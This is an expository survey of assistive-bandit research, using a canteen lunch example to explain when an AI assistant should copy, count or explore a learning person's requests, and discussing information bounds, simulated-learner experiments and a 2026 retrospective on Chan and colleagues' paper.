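When the simulated person already knew the rewards, the exploring stage disappeared, since the assistant had nothing to show them. This is good evidence that the assistant explores for the person's benefit, although it comes from typical runs of trained networks and not from a proof. The stages are also unusually easy to see in the preemptive mode. In the ordinary assistive bandit, the person makes a request in every round, so the assistant can keep observing while it exploits.

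The robot's best policy in the tea and coffee game has the same structure on a small scale, with one day of exploring and one of observing.

How long to explore depends on how many rounds remain. Suppose a greedy employee knows neither dish. The assistant brings each dish a fixed number of times, lets the employee choose once, and repeats that choice after that. The employee picks the curry 65% of the time after one plate of each dish and 84% of the time after five, assuming they toss a coin to break ties. Over 50 lunches, the pair loses an average of 5.3 good lunches with one plate of each and 3.4 with five. Over ten lunches, one plate of each does better, losing 1.1 good lunches, because trying five of each takes up all ten lunches and loses 1.5.

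The assistant has to observe for longer if the employee sometimes chooses by mistake. If they pick the dish they rate lower on 5% of days, an assistant that copies a single choice will copy a mistake 5% of the time. If it observes three choices and copies the majority, that falls to 0.7%, ignoring anything the employee learns from the three lunches.

All this relies on the person knowing what the assistant did. That is easy with soup and curry, but harder for someone steering a machine that quietly corrects their movements. *Proximal State Nudging* (2026) warns that people practising a skill with such help may credit a good result to their own wrong input. Its method guides learners towards situations from which they are likely to learn, and balances this against doing the task well. Bragg and Brunskill's *Fake It till You Make It* (2019) similarly presents an algorithm designed to support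 both performance and learning, tested on tasks that included flight control.

Skills differ from tastes, but the warning also applies to tastes. If a music service replaces a requested album with a similar one but still displays the requested title, a listener who enjoys the music will think better of the album they requested, not the one they heard. They will then request that title more often, and the assistant will count those requests.

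### Who pays for the trials

The person bears the losses from exploration, and under Proposition 2 these include losses from trials they never asked for. An employee who has known for years that they prefer curry still gets soup on the scheduled days, because the assistant can't be sure that they have finished learning. The schedule above includes nine soups in the first hundred lunches, which leaves the employee with 2.7 fewer good lunches.

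Slivkins and colleagues note that exploration can be wasteful and risky for the current user of a service, while the benefits go mainly to later users. In the assistive bandit, the person who bears the waste and risk also gets the benefit. But the employee benefits only if they stay long enough, and someone on a two-week contract may eat poor lunches during the exploration and leave before the lunches improve.

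Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2019), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, ask how far a system can explore while still serving each user's interests. They consider services such as navigation apps, which learn how congested a road is only by sending drivers down it. The strictest standard would require the app to act as a delegate, always choosing what the driver would choose if they knew everything the app knows. This amounts to the greedy rule, and Bahar and colleagues observe that a delegate rarely learns much.

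They propose a weaker guarantee. Each user has a default option, the one they would choose without the system. The system may recommend another option, or pick randomly among several, only if the expected reward is at least as high as the default's, given everything the system knows by then.

In their example, three options have expected rewards of 15, 10 and 5. Each option's actual reward is fixed, and one trial reveals it. The first user takes the default, which has an expected reward of 15. If its actual reward is 12, the system can never try the others. If it is 4, the system can try both. If it is 8, the system can't recommend the weakest option by itself, but it can include it in a lottery that chooses the middle option with a probability of at least 60% and the weakest otherwise, because the expected reward is then at least 8.

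This guarantee suits a system that serves a different user each time. If it applied to every lunch of a single employee, one poor curry would rule out the curry for good. The curry's expected value would then be 1/3 and the soup's 1/2, so no lottery that includes the curry could match the soup.

Over a series of lunches, the same trial can be in the employee's interest. Choosing another curry over soup lowers the chance of a good lunch that day by $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$. But the employee estimates a one-in-three chance that the curry will be good, which would make further curries worth trying, and these may show that curry is the better dish. If the assistant and the employee make the best use of each result, the later gains make up for the initial loss on average when at least 11 lunches remain, counting that one. With ten or fewer, the employee should stay with soup. This calculation uses only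 what the employee knows after one poor curry, not the true figure of 80%.

It also leaves out the annoyance of getting the wrong lunch. Bahar and colleagues argue that users could see deliberately inferior recommendations as a betrayal of trust. An employee who felt that way might start buying lunch elsewhere. One way to reduce the annoyance is to suggest the curry and let the employee decline, though a greedy employee with a low opinion of it probably would. Experiments are needed to find out how people actually respond.

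The exploring stage can also bring benefits that the person would never have sought. In *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later*, Chan mentions durian, cilantro and bell peppers as foods that people may not be able to judge before trying. Someone put off by the smell of durian will not order it, so an assistant that copies or counts requests will never bring it. Only an assistant that explores can show them that they like it, but it will also serve durian to people who turn out to hate it.

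### Trials that cannot be undone

The bandit model assumes that a bad trial does no lasting harm, like a poor lunch. Each option's rewards stay the same however often the assistant tries it, and the person is still there in the next round, so later rounds can make up for any mistake. When these assumptions fail, an assistant that tries every option forever is much more dangerous.

Suppose one dish has a one-in-a-thousand chance of giving the employee a severe allergic reaction each time they eat it. On the schedule above, they would eat it 100 times in 10,000 lunches, and the chance of at least one reaction would be about 10%. If the trials went on forever, a reaction would be certain.

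Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) prove a far more general result of this kind in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider agents that approach the best possible behaviour in every environment a computer could simulate. Such an agent has to keep trying everything. If no course of action leads to near-perfect rewards forever, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently impossible for the agent to bring about. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or too restricted to destroy itself.

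Their theorem concerns a single agent, and the assistant in Proposition 2 needs to master only a bandit problem. But both guarantees depend on trying everything indefinitely, which is safe only if nothing irreversible can happen.

The first trial can be dangerous. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) studies a system that can either act or abstain. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and no information. Acting gives a reward of at most 1 but can be arbitrarily bad, though the reward can fall only at a limited rate as situations become less familiar. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, a system that always acts in the first round can have infinite expected regret. Liaw and Plaut instead let the system learn only within a trusted region of situations close to the familiar ones. They also prove that if every situation is far from familiar, no algorithm can guarantee that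 its average regret falls to zero. In the canteen, a cautious assistant would begin with dishes that resemble those the employee has already eaten safely, and it might never get to the durian.

A system can also avoid dangerous trials by asking for help. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proposes that a system should recognise unfamiliar situations and turn to a mentor, who can steer it away from harmful actions before it tries them. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that also leaves exploration to a mentor. It defers more readily when it expects to learn more, and over time it performs at least as well as the mentor while deferring less and less.

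In the assistive bandit, the person can't be a mentor about their own tastes because they are still learning them, but they may know which trials are dangerous. For example, an employee who doesn't know whether they would like the curry probably knows whether they are allergic to peanuts. Asking about allergies before the first trial would remove a risk that the assistant could otherwise discover only by causing harm.

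Caution about exploring matters more for AI agents that act on a person's behalf than for an assistant that orders lunch. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) notes that many of the actions such agents might take are difficult or impossible to reverse, and that an early action can limit later corrections. An agent could reasonably play someone an unfamiliar album to find out whether they like it, but it should not resign from their job to find out whether they would enjoy being self-employed.

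### Choosing between copying, counting and exploring

The case for copying the person's choices is strongest when the assistant can't tell an experiment from a slip. If the assistant copies a slip, the employee loses 0.3 of a good lunch, once. If it overrules an experiment, the employee can lose 0.3 per lunch for years if that keeps them from finding out that they prefer the other dish. So an assistant should usually carry out unusual requests early in a relationship, if they are safe. Copying is also enough for someone who experiments well by themselves, such as the epsilon-greedy employee, who needed only the curries they asked for.

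Counting requests suits people who have finished learning what they want but still make mistakes. A long run of identical requests is poor evidence that someone has finished learning, since a learner who never gets the alternative produces the same run. Unchanged requests are better evidence if the person has recently had several plates of each dish. In that case, the assistant can overrule a request that breaks the pattern at little risk.

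The assistant should explore for people who would otherwise stop trying options too soon, such as the greedy learner who has had one bad curry or the pessimist who won't try a second drink. Exploring is worthwhile if many rounds remain, the person can see what they are getting and doesn't much mind, and a bad trial does no lasting harm. When a trial could do lasting harm, the assistant should ask or abstain, even if the person may then never discover the option they would have liked best.

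A sensible assistant would change its approach over time. For a new employee with a year of lunches ahead, it could ask about allergies, bring each of the two dishes several times in the first few weeks, and then follow every request. It would overrule an occasional odd request only after the employee had eaten both dishes so often that another plate of either was unlikely to change what they asked for.

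## How much a learner's choices tell the assistant

An assistant that explores on a person's behalf can learn how the trials went only from what the person requests next. How much the next request reveals depends on the person's learning rule. Chan and colleagues found that someone who chooses badly alone can be very easy to help. A person following one such rule would keep missing out on good lunches forever without an assistant, but can do as well as the best possible bandit strategy with one.

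### A poor learner who hides nothing

The rule is win-stay-lose-shift, under which the employee repeats a good dish and switches after a poor one:

$$h_t = \begin{cases} a_{t-1} & \text{if } r_{t-1} = 1 \\ \text{a random other arm} & \text{if } r_{t-1} = 0 \end{cases}$$

Someone who follows this rule alone keeps making mistakes at the same rate because they ignore everything before the last lunch. If the better of two dishes succeeds with probability $p$ and the other with probability $q$, a formula that Robbins derived for two coins gives a long-run loss per lunch of

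$$(p - q) \times \frac{1 - p}{(1 - p) + (1 - q)}$$

where the fraction is the share of days on which the person eats the worse dish. With curry at 80% and soup at 50%, the employee eats soup on 29% of days and loses 0.086 good lunches per day. That is better than tossing a coin every day, which would lose 0.15, but it never improves. The employee loses about 86 good lunches in the first thousand and about 857 in the first ten thousand.

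With an assistant, the same habit becomes useful. The employee asks for the dish they have just eaten if it was good, and for a different one if it was poor. The assistant sees this request before it chooses the next lunch, so it can work out every reward so far and use any bandit strategy. For rewards of 0 or 1, an assistant paired with a win-stay-lose-shift learner can therefore match the lowest expected regret that any strategy could achieve by seeing the rewards directly (Proposition 5). With a good strategy, the employee would miss about 3 more good lunches over ten thousand lunches than over one thousand, compared with 771 more if they chose alone.

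Suppose the canteen adds a salad, and the assistant plans to bring each dish twice and then whichever has done best:

| Lunch | Request | What the assistant infers | Assistant brings | Reward (only the employee sees it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Soup | Nothing yet | Curry | 1 |
| 2 | Curry | The curry was good | Soup | 0 |
| 3 | Curry | The soup was poor | Salad | 1 |
| 4 | Salad | The salad was good | Curry | 1 |
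| 5 | Curry | The curry was good | Soup | 1 |
| 6 | Soup | The soup was good | Salad | 0 |
| 7 | Soup | The salad was poor | Curry | 1 |

By the seventh lunch, the assistant knows that the curry was good both times and that each of the other dishes was good once in two tries. It brings curry even though the employee asked for soup. The request showed only that the salad had been poor, because the employee chose soup over curry at random. An assistant that counted requests would have found soup and curry tied at three each. Two plates of each dish are weak evidence, but the assistant could use the same method to follow a better plan.

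A more sensible learner can reveal less to the assistant. After 80 good curries out of 100, an employee who goes by averages will ask for curry again whether or not today's was good. This keeps them from overreacting to one bad plate, but the assistant can't tell from the request how today's lunch went. In the earlier week of lunches with a greedy employee, three different histories still fitted the requests by Friday, whereas only one would have if the employee had used win-stay-lose-shift.

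A learner's requests can help the assistant even if they make no sense as choices. Chan and colleagues also describe a person who requests one arm after a reward of 1 and another after a reward of 0, regardless of which arm produced the reward. Suppose the employee asks for soup after every good lunch and curry after every poor one. Without an assistant, they would eat soup on 62% of days and lose 0.18 good lunches per day, which is worse than tossing a coin. An assistant that knew this rule could tell from each request whether the last lunch was good, so it could still help them as well as it could help anyone.

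Chan and colleagues called it surprising that better learners don't always make better partners. In 2026, Chan wrote that this had seemed fairly obvious to him, since people in a cooperative game can do better by informing their partner than by choosing what would be best alone. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper 7 years later* describes the human in the original assistance game as "acting informatively rather than optimally", as when the office worker made one paperclip and one staple. But the office worker knew what they wanted and chose to signal it, whereas a win-stay-lose-shift learner doesn't know which dish is best and needn't intend to tell the assistant anything.

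### Rewards finer than good and poor

Proposition 5 depends on rewards having only two possible values. Suppose the employee scores lunches from 0 to 1 and repeats any dish that scores above 0.5. A stew that always scores 0.6 would be repeated every time, but a fish dish that scores 1 on half of days and 0.4 on the rest would be repeated only half the time. The assistant would conclude that the stew was better, although the fish has a higher average score of 0.7.

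A better code solves this problem. In *One-bit feedback is sufficient for upper confidence bound policies*, Vial, Shakkottai and Srikant (2020) study a decision-maker that picks arms but never sees the rewards, such as a base station that controls remote sensors. After each pull, an observer at that arm sends back a single bit. Over several pulls, the observer uses these bits to send a rounded version of the arm's average reward, with longer messages as the average becomes more reliable. In the long run, the decision-maker's regret is no higher than if it had seen every reward.

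In the canteen, the assistant would learn from the employee's request after the first curry whether that curry scored above a half. It would learn from the requests after the second and third curries, taken together, which quarter of the scale contained the average score of the first two curries. People don't order lunch this way, so the result shows what one bit per round can achieve, not what an assistant should expect from people. Hanna, Yang and Fragouli find in *Solving Multi-Arm Bandit Using a Few Bits of Communication* (2021) that as few as 3 bits per reward can preserve the regret guarantee of any no-regret strategy. A single request from a menu of eight dishes could convey 3 bits, but again only if the person and the assistant had agreed on a code.

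### How much information the assistant needs

Chan and colleagues also work out how much an assistant must learn from requests to choose well. They measure this with mutual information, the amount by which seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Its unit is the bit, the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If each of $N$ arms is equally likely to be the best, identifying it takes $\log_2 N$ bits, or 2 bits for four arms.

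Their Proposition 6 concerns an assistant whose chance of executing a wrong arm in round $t$ is at most $f$. The requests up to that round must then carry at least this much information about the best arm, $j^*$:

$$I(j^*; h_1, \ldots, h_t) \ge (1 - f)\log_2 N - 1$$

The proof uses Fano's inequality, a standard result that links the chance of a wrong guess to the uncertainty that remains after the guess. Scarlett and Cevher (2019), in *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation*, explain it by imagining someone who sees the guess and wants to know the truth. They can first ask whether the guess is right, and the answer is worth at most 1 bit. If it is wrong, which happens with a probability of at most $f$, they still have to find the right option among the other $N - 1$, which takes at most $\log_2 (N - 1)$ bits. Here the guess is the arm that the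 assistant executes, so the uncertainty left after seeing it is

$$H(j^* \mid a_t) \le 1 + f \log_2 (N - 1)$$

The uncertainty at the start was $\log_2 N$. The executed arm must account for the difference, and the assistant can't put more information about the best arm into its choice than it got from the requests. Therefore

$$I(j^*; h_1, \ldots, h_t) \ge I(j^*; a_t) \ge \log_2 N - f\log_2(N-1) - 1$$

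Replacing $N - 1$ with $N$ makes the right-hand side slightly smaller and gives the proposition.

For an assistant that is wrong at most 10% of the time, the minimum is 0.8 bits with four arms and 2.6 bits with 16. With two arms, the formula gives $-f$, which is useless because information is never negative. Scarlett and Cevher point out that this comes from allowing a full bit for the first question. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the answer is fairly predictable and worth only 0.47 bits. Using that figure raises all the minimums:

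| Number of arms | Bits needed to identify the best arm | Minimum from Proposition 6 | Minimum from the sharper form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | None | 0.53 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.37 |
| 16 | 4 | 2.6 | 3.14 |

A request from a menu of four dishes can carry up to 2 bits, so someone who knew the best dish could identify it with one order. A learner can't do this because their requests depend on what they have experienced so far. Corollary 7 therefore requires the requests to carry at least as many bits about the person's past lunches and rewards as Proposition 6 requires about the best arm. The lunches must also be informative about which dish is best. If all success rates were equally likely at the start, one good curry would raise the probability that curry beats soup only from 1/2 to 2/3, however clearly the employee reported it.

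The assistant therefore can't just bring the dish most likely to be best each day. For regret to grow only logarithmically, the chance of a wrong choice has to fall roughly in proportion to $1/t$, and Chan and colleagues conclude that no learner's requests can make this possible unless the pair tries every arm often enough.

These bounds concern only which arm is best, which is all the assistant needs to know in a bandit and may be all it can learn by watching. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a no-regret learner's choices in general reveal the learner's favourite option but not how the learner values the rest. They leave open what an observer could gain by acting through the learner. When the learner follows win-stay-lose-shift, the assistant gains a lot, because it can bring any dish it wants to know about and see from the next request whether the dish was good.

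### Why predictable learners are easier to help

Proposition 6 gives only a minimum, so it doesn't guarantee that an assistant with more information will do better. Chan and colleagues tested whether it does in simulations with four arms, rewards of 0 or 1, and fifty rounds. For each kind of learner, they trained an assistant, measured how much information the first five requests carried about the best arm, and compared this with the pair's regret over all fifty rounds.

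Two learning rules came in versions with different amounts of randomness. Epsilon-greedy learners chose at random in 0%, 2%, 5% or 10% of rounds. Thompson-sampling learners normally make one random draw per arm, but some versions averaged 2, 3, 10 or 30 draws per arm. Another version averaged infinitely many, which removes the randomness.

Learners whose early requests carried more information had lower regret with an assistant. The correlation across the 12 learners was strong ($r(10) = -0.82$, $p < 0.001$), with differences in early information accounting for about two-thirds of the variation in regret. Most of the learners were versions of the same two rules, so the correlation could be weaker across a wider range of learners. Within each rule, though, the less random versions also tended to be easier to help.

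Randomness makes requests harder to interpret because the same request can follow either a good lunch or a poor one. Suppose an employee has eaten one curry and no soup, and initially considered every success rate equally likely. A greedy employee asks for curry again if it was good and for soup if it was poor, so the assistant learns the reward exactly. With ordinary Thompson sampling, the employee asks for curry two-thirds of the time if it was good and one-third of the time if it was poor. If both outcomes were equally likely beforehand, the greedy request gives the assistant 1 bit of information about the reward, while the Thompson-sampling request gives only 0.08 bits.

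Someone choosing alone needs some randomness in their choices to return to dishes that were disappointing at first. If an assistant brings them those dishes anyway, the randomness is mostly a hindrance.

A learner's choices can be predictable without being informative. An employee who orders curry every day regardless of how it tastes reveals nothing about their lunches. Some randomness does no harm. A win-stay-lose-shift learner picks the next dish at random after a poor lunch, but any switch reveals that the lunch was poor. Learners who choose well can also be informative. The Gittins index, a very good rule for a person alone, was one of the two most informative rules in the simulations. The other was win-stay-lose-shift, and help from a trained assistant reduced its regret to 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner without help.

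### When signals are costly or misread

The employee in the trace could ask for soup without losing any good lunches because the assistant was free to bring curry. In the other two modes that Chan and colleagues studied, the person's choice always takes effect. Suppose the employee and the assistant take turns choosing between curry and soup, and the assistant already knows that curry is better, so it brings curry on all of its turns. Curry is poor 20% of the time, and after each poor curry the employee switches to soup and gets it. On average, this loses 0.06 good lunches on each of the employee's turns, or 0.03 per lunch overall, for as long as the arrangement lasts.

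Chan and colleagues found win-stay-lose-shift less attractive in these modes for this reason, although more predictable learners were still easier to help. Outside the simulations, many assistants can only make suggestions, or act when the person hasn't. A person who switched after every disappointment would give these assistants information but would also keep making bad choices.

The assistant also has to know which rule the person follows. If it had the employee's soup-and-curry code backwards, it would record every good lunch as poor. Curry would appear to succeed 20% of the time and soup 50%, so the assistant would settle on soup. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac discuss a related concern, that when a person already knows their goal, a robot may read their actions as signals they never meant to send.

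A less obvious mistake is to assume that someone follows win-stay-lose-shift when they go by averages. Suppose an employee knows they enjoy the soup half the time and has had three poor curries in a row, so they estimate a 1/5 chance of enjoying the curry. If the assistant brings another curry and it is good, the estimate rises only to 1/3, so they ask for soup again. The assistant takes the switch to mean that the curry was poor, so it rates the curry lower even though the employee now rates it higher. In the simulations, an assistant trained to help win-stay-lose-shift learners left epsilon-greedy learners worse off than with no assistant.

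## Tests with simulated learners

For most learning rules, the theorems don't identify the best assistant or how much it would help, so Chan and colleagues estimated this with simulations. For each rule, they programmed a simulated learner, trained an assistant to help it, and compared the pair's regret with that of the learner alone. They also paired the assistants with learners they had not been trained to help, to test the effect of wrong assumptions about how a person learns.

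### Training without tracking beliefs

Chan and colleagues judged explicit planning over the person's possible memories too slow for large experiments. It is also harder than the inverse bandit problem, in which an observer only has to estimate the rewards from a learner's choices. They instead trained a recurrent neural network, which carries information from earlier rounds forward in a set of numbers whose meaning nobody specifies in advance. Each cycle of training has three steps:

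1. Draw a success rate for each arm from the prior, the assumed distribution of success rates.
2. Simulate a full game. In each round the learning rule makes a request. The network receives that request and the last arm it executed, and gives each arm a probability. The program picks an arm using these probabilities, and the simulated person sees the reward.
3. After 5,000 games, adjust the network so that it is more likely to repeat choices that led to high rewards.

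The adjustment in the last step is called a policy gradient. In its simplest form, it moves the network's weights, $w$, in the direction

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} (G_t - b_t)\, \nabla_w \log \pi_w(a_t \mid h_1, a_1, \ldots, h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, h_t)$$

averaged over the games. Here $\pi_w$ is the probability that the network gave to the arm it executed, $G_t$ is the total reward from round $t$ to the end of the game, and $b_t$ is a prediction of that total. If the rewards are better than predicted, the network becomes more likely to execute the same arm after a similar history. Chan and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a version that limits how far the network can change in one step. They ran 100 cycles, or half a million simulated games, for each assistant.

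Designers can use the rewards in the training formula because the computer generated them, but the finished network doesn't need them as input. But the network learns about people only from the simulated person, so a designer who picks the wrong learning rule builds that mistake into the assistant.

### How much the assistants helped

Like the information tests, the games had four arms and 50 rounds, which is like choosing lunch from a menu of four dishes every workday for ten weeks. Each arm's success rate was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of four dishes would then succeed 80% of the time on average, so someone who always chose it would average 40 good lunches. Someone who chose at random would average 25, for a regret of 15.

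The five learners followed epsilon-greedy with epsilon at 0.1, win-stay-lose-shift, Thompson sampling, the Gittins index, and the upper credible limit. Researchers have used the last, a noisy variant of the upper confidence bound, to model how people play bandits. For comparison, a sixth simulated person knew all the success rates, chose the best arm 90% of the time, and otherwise picked at random.

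Across 100,000 test games per condition, the trained assistants reduced the regret of every learner except the one that followed the Gittins index. Win-stay-lose-shift learners gained most. Their regret fell from about 7.3 to 3.5, close to the unassisted Gittins learner's 3.2. Upper-credible-limit learners gained 2.4 good lunches, epsilon-greedy learners 2.1, and Thompson-sampling learners only 0.6.

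The Gittins learner got 0.7 fewer good lunches with help than without it. An assistant can always avoid this loss by copying every request, so training had not found the best policy. Chan and colleagues attribute the loss to their approximate method. The results therefore show that a trained network can help these learners, but not how much the best possible assistant would. Chan had checked some of the networks against a conventional planner and wrote in 2026 that the paper should have included more of those checks.

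Assistance also helped epsilon-greedy, win-stay-lose-shift and upper-credible-limit learners in the turn-taking and preemptive modes.

### When the assistant expects someone else

The most useful results come from the mismatched pairs. The table shows some of these results as the change in the number of good lunches out of 50 compared with having no assistant. The averages in the last row weight the five learners equally and leave out the fully informed person.

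| Actual person | Assistant trained for this person | Assistant trained for epsilon-greedy | Assistant trained for the Gittins index | Assistant trained for a fully informed person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy | +2.13 | +2.13 | −0.11 | −3.95 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | +0.94 | −2.21 | −1.97 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | +0.33 | −1.53 | −0.19 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.76 | +0.74 | +1.28 |
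| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.09 | −0.71 | −1.50 |
| Fully informed, with slips | +1.46 | +0.24 | −3.09 | +1.46 |
| Average of the five learners | +1.64 | +0.81 | −0.76 | −1.27 |

The assistant in the last column is built on the usual assumption that people are noisily optimal, and it works almost perfectly for people who are. A fully informed person who picks at random in 10% of rounds loses 1.5 good lunches in 50, and the assistant recovers 1.46 of them. But it left four of the five learners worse off than they were without an assistant. An epsilon-greedy learner had about six fewer good lunches with it than with an assistant trained for epsilon-greedy learners.

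A short calculation suggests why. The fully informed person requests the best dish 92.5% of the time, including random picks of it, and each other dish 2.5% of the time. An assistant that reasoned perfectly from these figures would be 92.5% sure of the best dish after one request and 99.8% sure after two requests for the same dish. But a new employee's first request is a guess, with a 25% chance of being right. If that lunch is good, the employee will probably ask for it again, though one good lunch makes the dish only 40% likely to be the best of the four. The assistant becomes nearly certain after two days and starts to overrule requests for other dishes.

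People usually do better with an assistant that assumes they are learning than with one that assumes they are fully informed, even if it assumes the wrong kind of learning. In the full table, this was true in 16 of the 20 cases in which an assistant trained for one kind of learner was paired with another. But in 11 of the 20, the person would have done better with no assistant. Epsilon-greedy learners gained only from the assistant trained for them.

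That assistant was also the most versatile, helping all four learners who had room to improve as well as the fully informed person. Its average gain across the five learners was the highest, at 0.81, so a designer who thought them equally likely would do best to choose it. Chan and colleagues don't explain why it transfers so well. One possible reason is that an epsilon-greedy learner usually asks for whatever has gone best so far but sometimes asks for something at random, so an assistant trained on such requests would treat them as evidence without relying too heavily on any single one.

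The assistant trained for the Gittins index was a poor choice for almost everyone. Chan and colleagues write that it hurt performance "across the board", although their table shows a gain of 0.74 for upper-credible-limit learners. The fully informed person lost 3.09 good lunches with this assistant, twice as many as alone. A Gittins learner leaves a dish only when its results make another look more promising, so the assistant may have mistaken random slips for signs of bad lunches.

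*Human irrationality* (2021) reports a similar pattern for a program that infers rewards from behaviour without helping anyone. With the correct model, the program inferred rewards better for some kinds of irrationality than for others, but these differences were far smaller than the harm from wrongly assuming that people follow the softmax formula. In one example, a person heads for a nearby reward because they don't look far enough ahead to notice a better one. A program that assumes they noticed both infers that they don't much value the better one.

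### Cautious people and forgetful people

Koller and colleagues simulated a cautious person who follows the upper confidence bound but perceives rewards and probabilities as cumulative prospect theory describes. In this psychological model, losses weigh more than gains, small probabilities seem larger than they are, and the difference between two large rewards seems smaller than the same difference between two small ones.

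The robot sees a label for each reward but not its value to the person. It looks for values that would explain the person's past choices if the person saw the world in this distorted way, then removes the distortion from those values and picks the arm with the highest expected reward. Unlike the neural networks, this method needs no training in advance, but Koller and colleagues gave the robot the exact parameters of the distortion.

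When the riskier arm was better, the robot's small improvement narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.058). In a second bandit, where the safer arm was better, the cautious person earned 161.4 alone and 159.2 with the robot, a significant loss (p = 0.012). An unbiased learner earned only 155.9. In both bandits, correcting the bias moved the result towards that of an unbiased learner, which lowered earnings in the second because caution happened to help there. Koller and colleagues tested only these two bandits, so their results don't show whether correcting the bias helps on average.

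*More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) studies people who choose badly because they forget. A simulated person has to look at an object in a room at the bottom of a T-shaped maze, then go to the matching end at the top. At every step, they may forget what they saw, and they plan as well as possible given how forgetful they are. Someone with a perfect memory looks once and goes straight to the goal. With a 40% chance of forgetting at each step, the person looks for longer before leaving, and with a 70% chance they go back to check. Someone who forgets immediately guesses without looking.

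The assistant watches these movements and keeps a list of candidate forgetting rates, with a set of possible memories for each. After every step, it gives more weight to the candidates that best predicted what the person did. Rates of 40% and 60% were hard to tell apart at first because they lead to similar behaviour, but the average error fell by 90% within 45 steps.

The assistant uses these estimates to choose between doing nothing, reminding the person of something they saw, and suggesting the next move, which carries a larger penalty than a reminder. Zhu and colleagues trained this part with PPO too, but they give their network an explicit estimate of the person's memory, so it doesn't have to learn its own. The trained assistant rarely intervened when the forgetting rate was 30% or lower. Between 40% and 80%, it gave many more reminders and suggestions, often just before the person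 had to turn left or right. At 90% and above, it relied more on suggestions, since the person would probably forget a reminder immediately.

A reminder leaves the choice to the person in a way that copying or overruling a request does not. In the canteen, an assistant could point out to an employee who always orders soup that they have eaten curry only once. It can do this from its own records, without knowing whether the employee enjoyed the curry.

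But the maze is an easier problem in other respects. The assistant knows where the goal is. It also knows how forgetting works, except for the rate, which it has to estimate. The simulated person always believes a reminder and follows a suggestion whenever they are unsure enough, but real people might ignore both. An assistant for someone with unsettled tastes would have to estimate what the person believes without knowing the right answer itself.

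### Larger tasks and real people

Chan and colleagues name two main limitations of their assistive bandit results. The environment doesn't change from round to round, and simple bandit rules stand in for people. The test games also used the same prior as the training games and, apart from the mismatched pairs, the same learner. With 100,000 test games, the results are unlikely to be due to chance, but running that many games doesn't make the simulated people more realistic.

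The training method may not work in a more complex environment. Laidlaw and colleagues used PPO to train a recurrent network as an assistant for their Minecraft task, and it gave essentially no help. The simulated player completed 71% of the house alone, with 200 block placements and removals. With the assistant, the figures were 72% and 203, and the assistant's own net contribution was zero. Laidlaw and colleagues think the network had too much to learn from one noisy signal, which had to teach it both what the player wanted and how to help. Most blocks it placed early in training were wrong, so it learned to place almost none.

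Their own method, which separates predicting from acting, produced an assistant that built 27% of the house. The assistant also helped real players, who rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 4.0 for an expert human assistant. The real players, like the simulated one, already knew what they wanted to build.

Laidlaw and colleagues also compared eight simulated players before choosing one to train with. Two learned only to build the house as efficiently as possible, and predicted real players' actions much worse than models trained on recordings of people. The one they chose combined planning with recordings of only five people.

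In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) measured how the realism of a simulated user affects the assistant trained with it. They trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and tested them with 283 people. The copy trained with a language model playing the part of a user was no better than the original assistant, winning 51% of comparisons against it. The copy trained with a simulated user based on a model that had learned from real people's messages won 58%.

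Suh and colleagues also tested assistants with simulated users they had not trained with, as Chan and colleagues did. The assistants trained with role-playing models did much worse with the more realistic simulated user, while the one trained with the realistic user also did well with the role-playing models. Testing an assistant with unfamiliar simulated users could therefore reveal that it is fragile before real people use it, provided that at least one of the simulated users behaves like a person.

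Other comparisons with people also suggest that an assistant's scores in simulation are likely to be too optimistic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language models that imitated users, and found that the imitations made the tasks too easy and gave uniformly positive feedback. An assistant trained only with simulated people can evidently still help real ones. In *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019), an assistant trained with artificial partners raised real people's scores, but by less than it had raised its training partner's, apparently because it had more trouble inferring what people wanted.

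### How the work has held up

Chan's own verdict in 2026 was mixed. He still thought the basic idea was sound. He saw the paper's main contributions as Proposition 4, on how an assistant can stop someone from learning, and perhaps the use of a trained network to solve such a difficult planning problem, though this sidestepped modelling how humans learn. He thought the paper would have been much stronger with a simple application to data from real people, even in a toy setting, in place of most of the theorems and many of the experiments.

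He also wrote that nobody in AI safety had really built on the work. His explanation was that assistance games were too hard to apply to large models and complicated tasks. By 2022, reinforcement learning from human feedback had become the standard approach. In that approach, the assistant does not act alongside a person or explicitly represent what the person is unsure about.

Research on assistance games since then has mostly studied people who know what they want. The 2026 algorithms of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues have guarantees that the neural networks lack. However, these algorithms require the person to follow a prescribed algorithm and the assistant to see the reward after each round, neither of which the assistive bandit assumes.

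The closest attempt to fill the gap that Chan describes comes from robotics and involved Anca Dragan, one of his co-authors. In *Towards Modeling and Influencing the Dynamics of Human Learning*, Tian, Tomizuka and colleagues (2023) fit a neural network to recordings of people learning a task, rather than choosing a learning rule in advance. They assume that each action is roughly the best one given what the person believes at the time. The network predicts how those beliefs change after each new observation, and a robot can use the predictions to plan what to show the person next. In a study with a robot arm, this planning helped participants get better at steering the arm.

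Applying the method to tastes would be harder. A robot arm can record the same movements that the person steering it sees and learns from. An employee who tries a curry learns from how much they enjoyed it, but the canteen records only what they ordered and ate.

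## Inferring preferences from someone who is still learning

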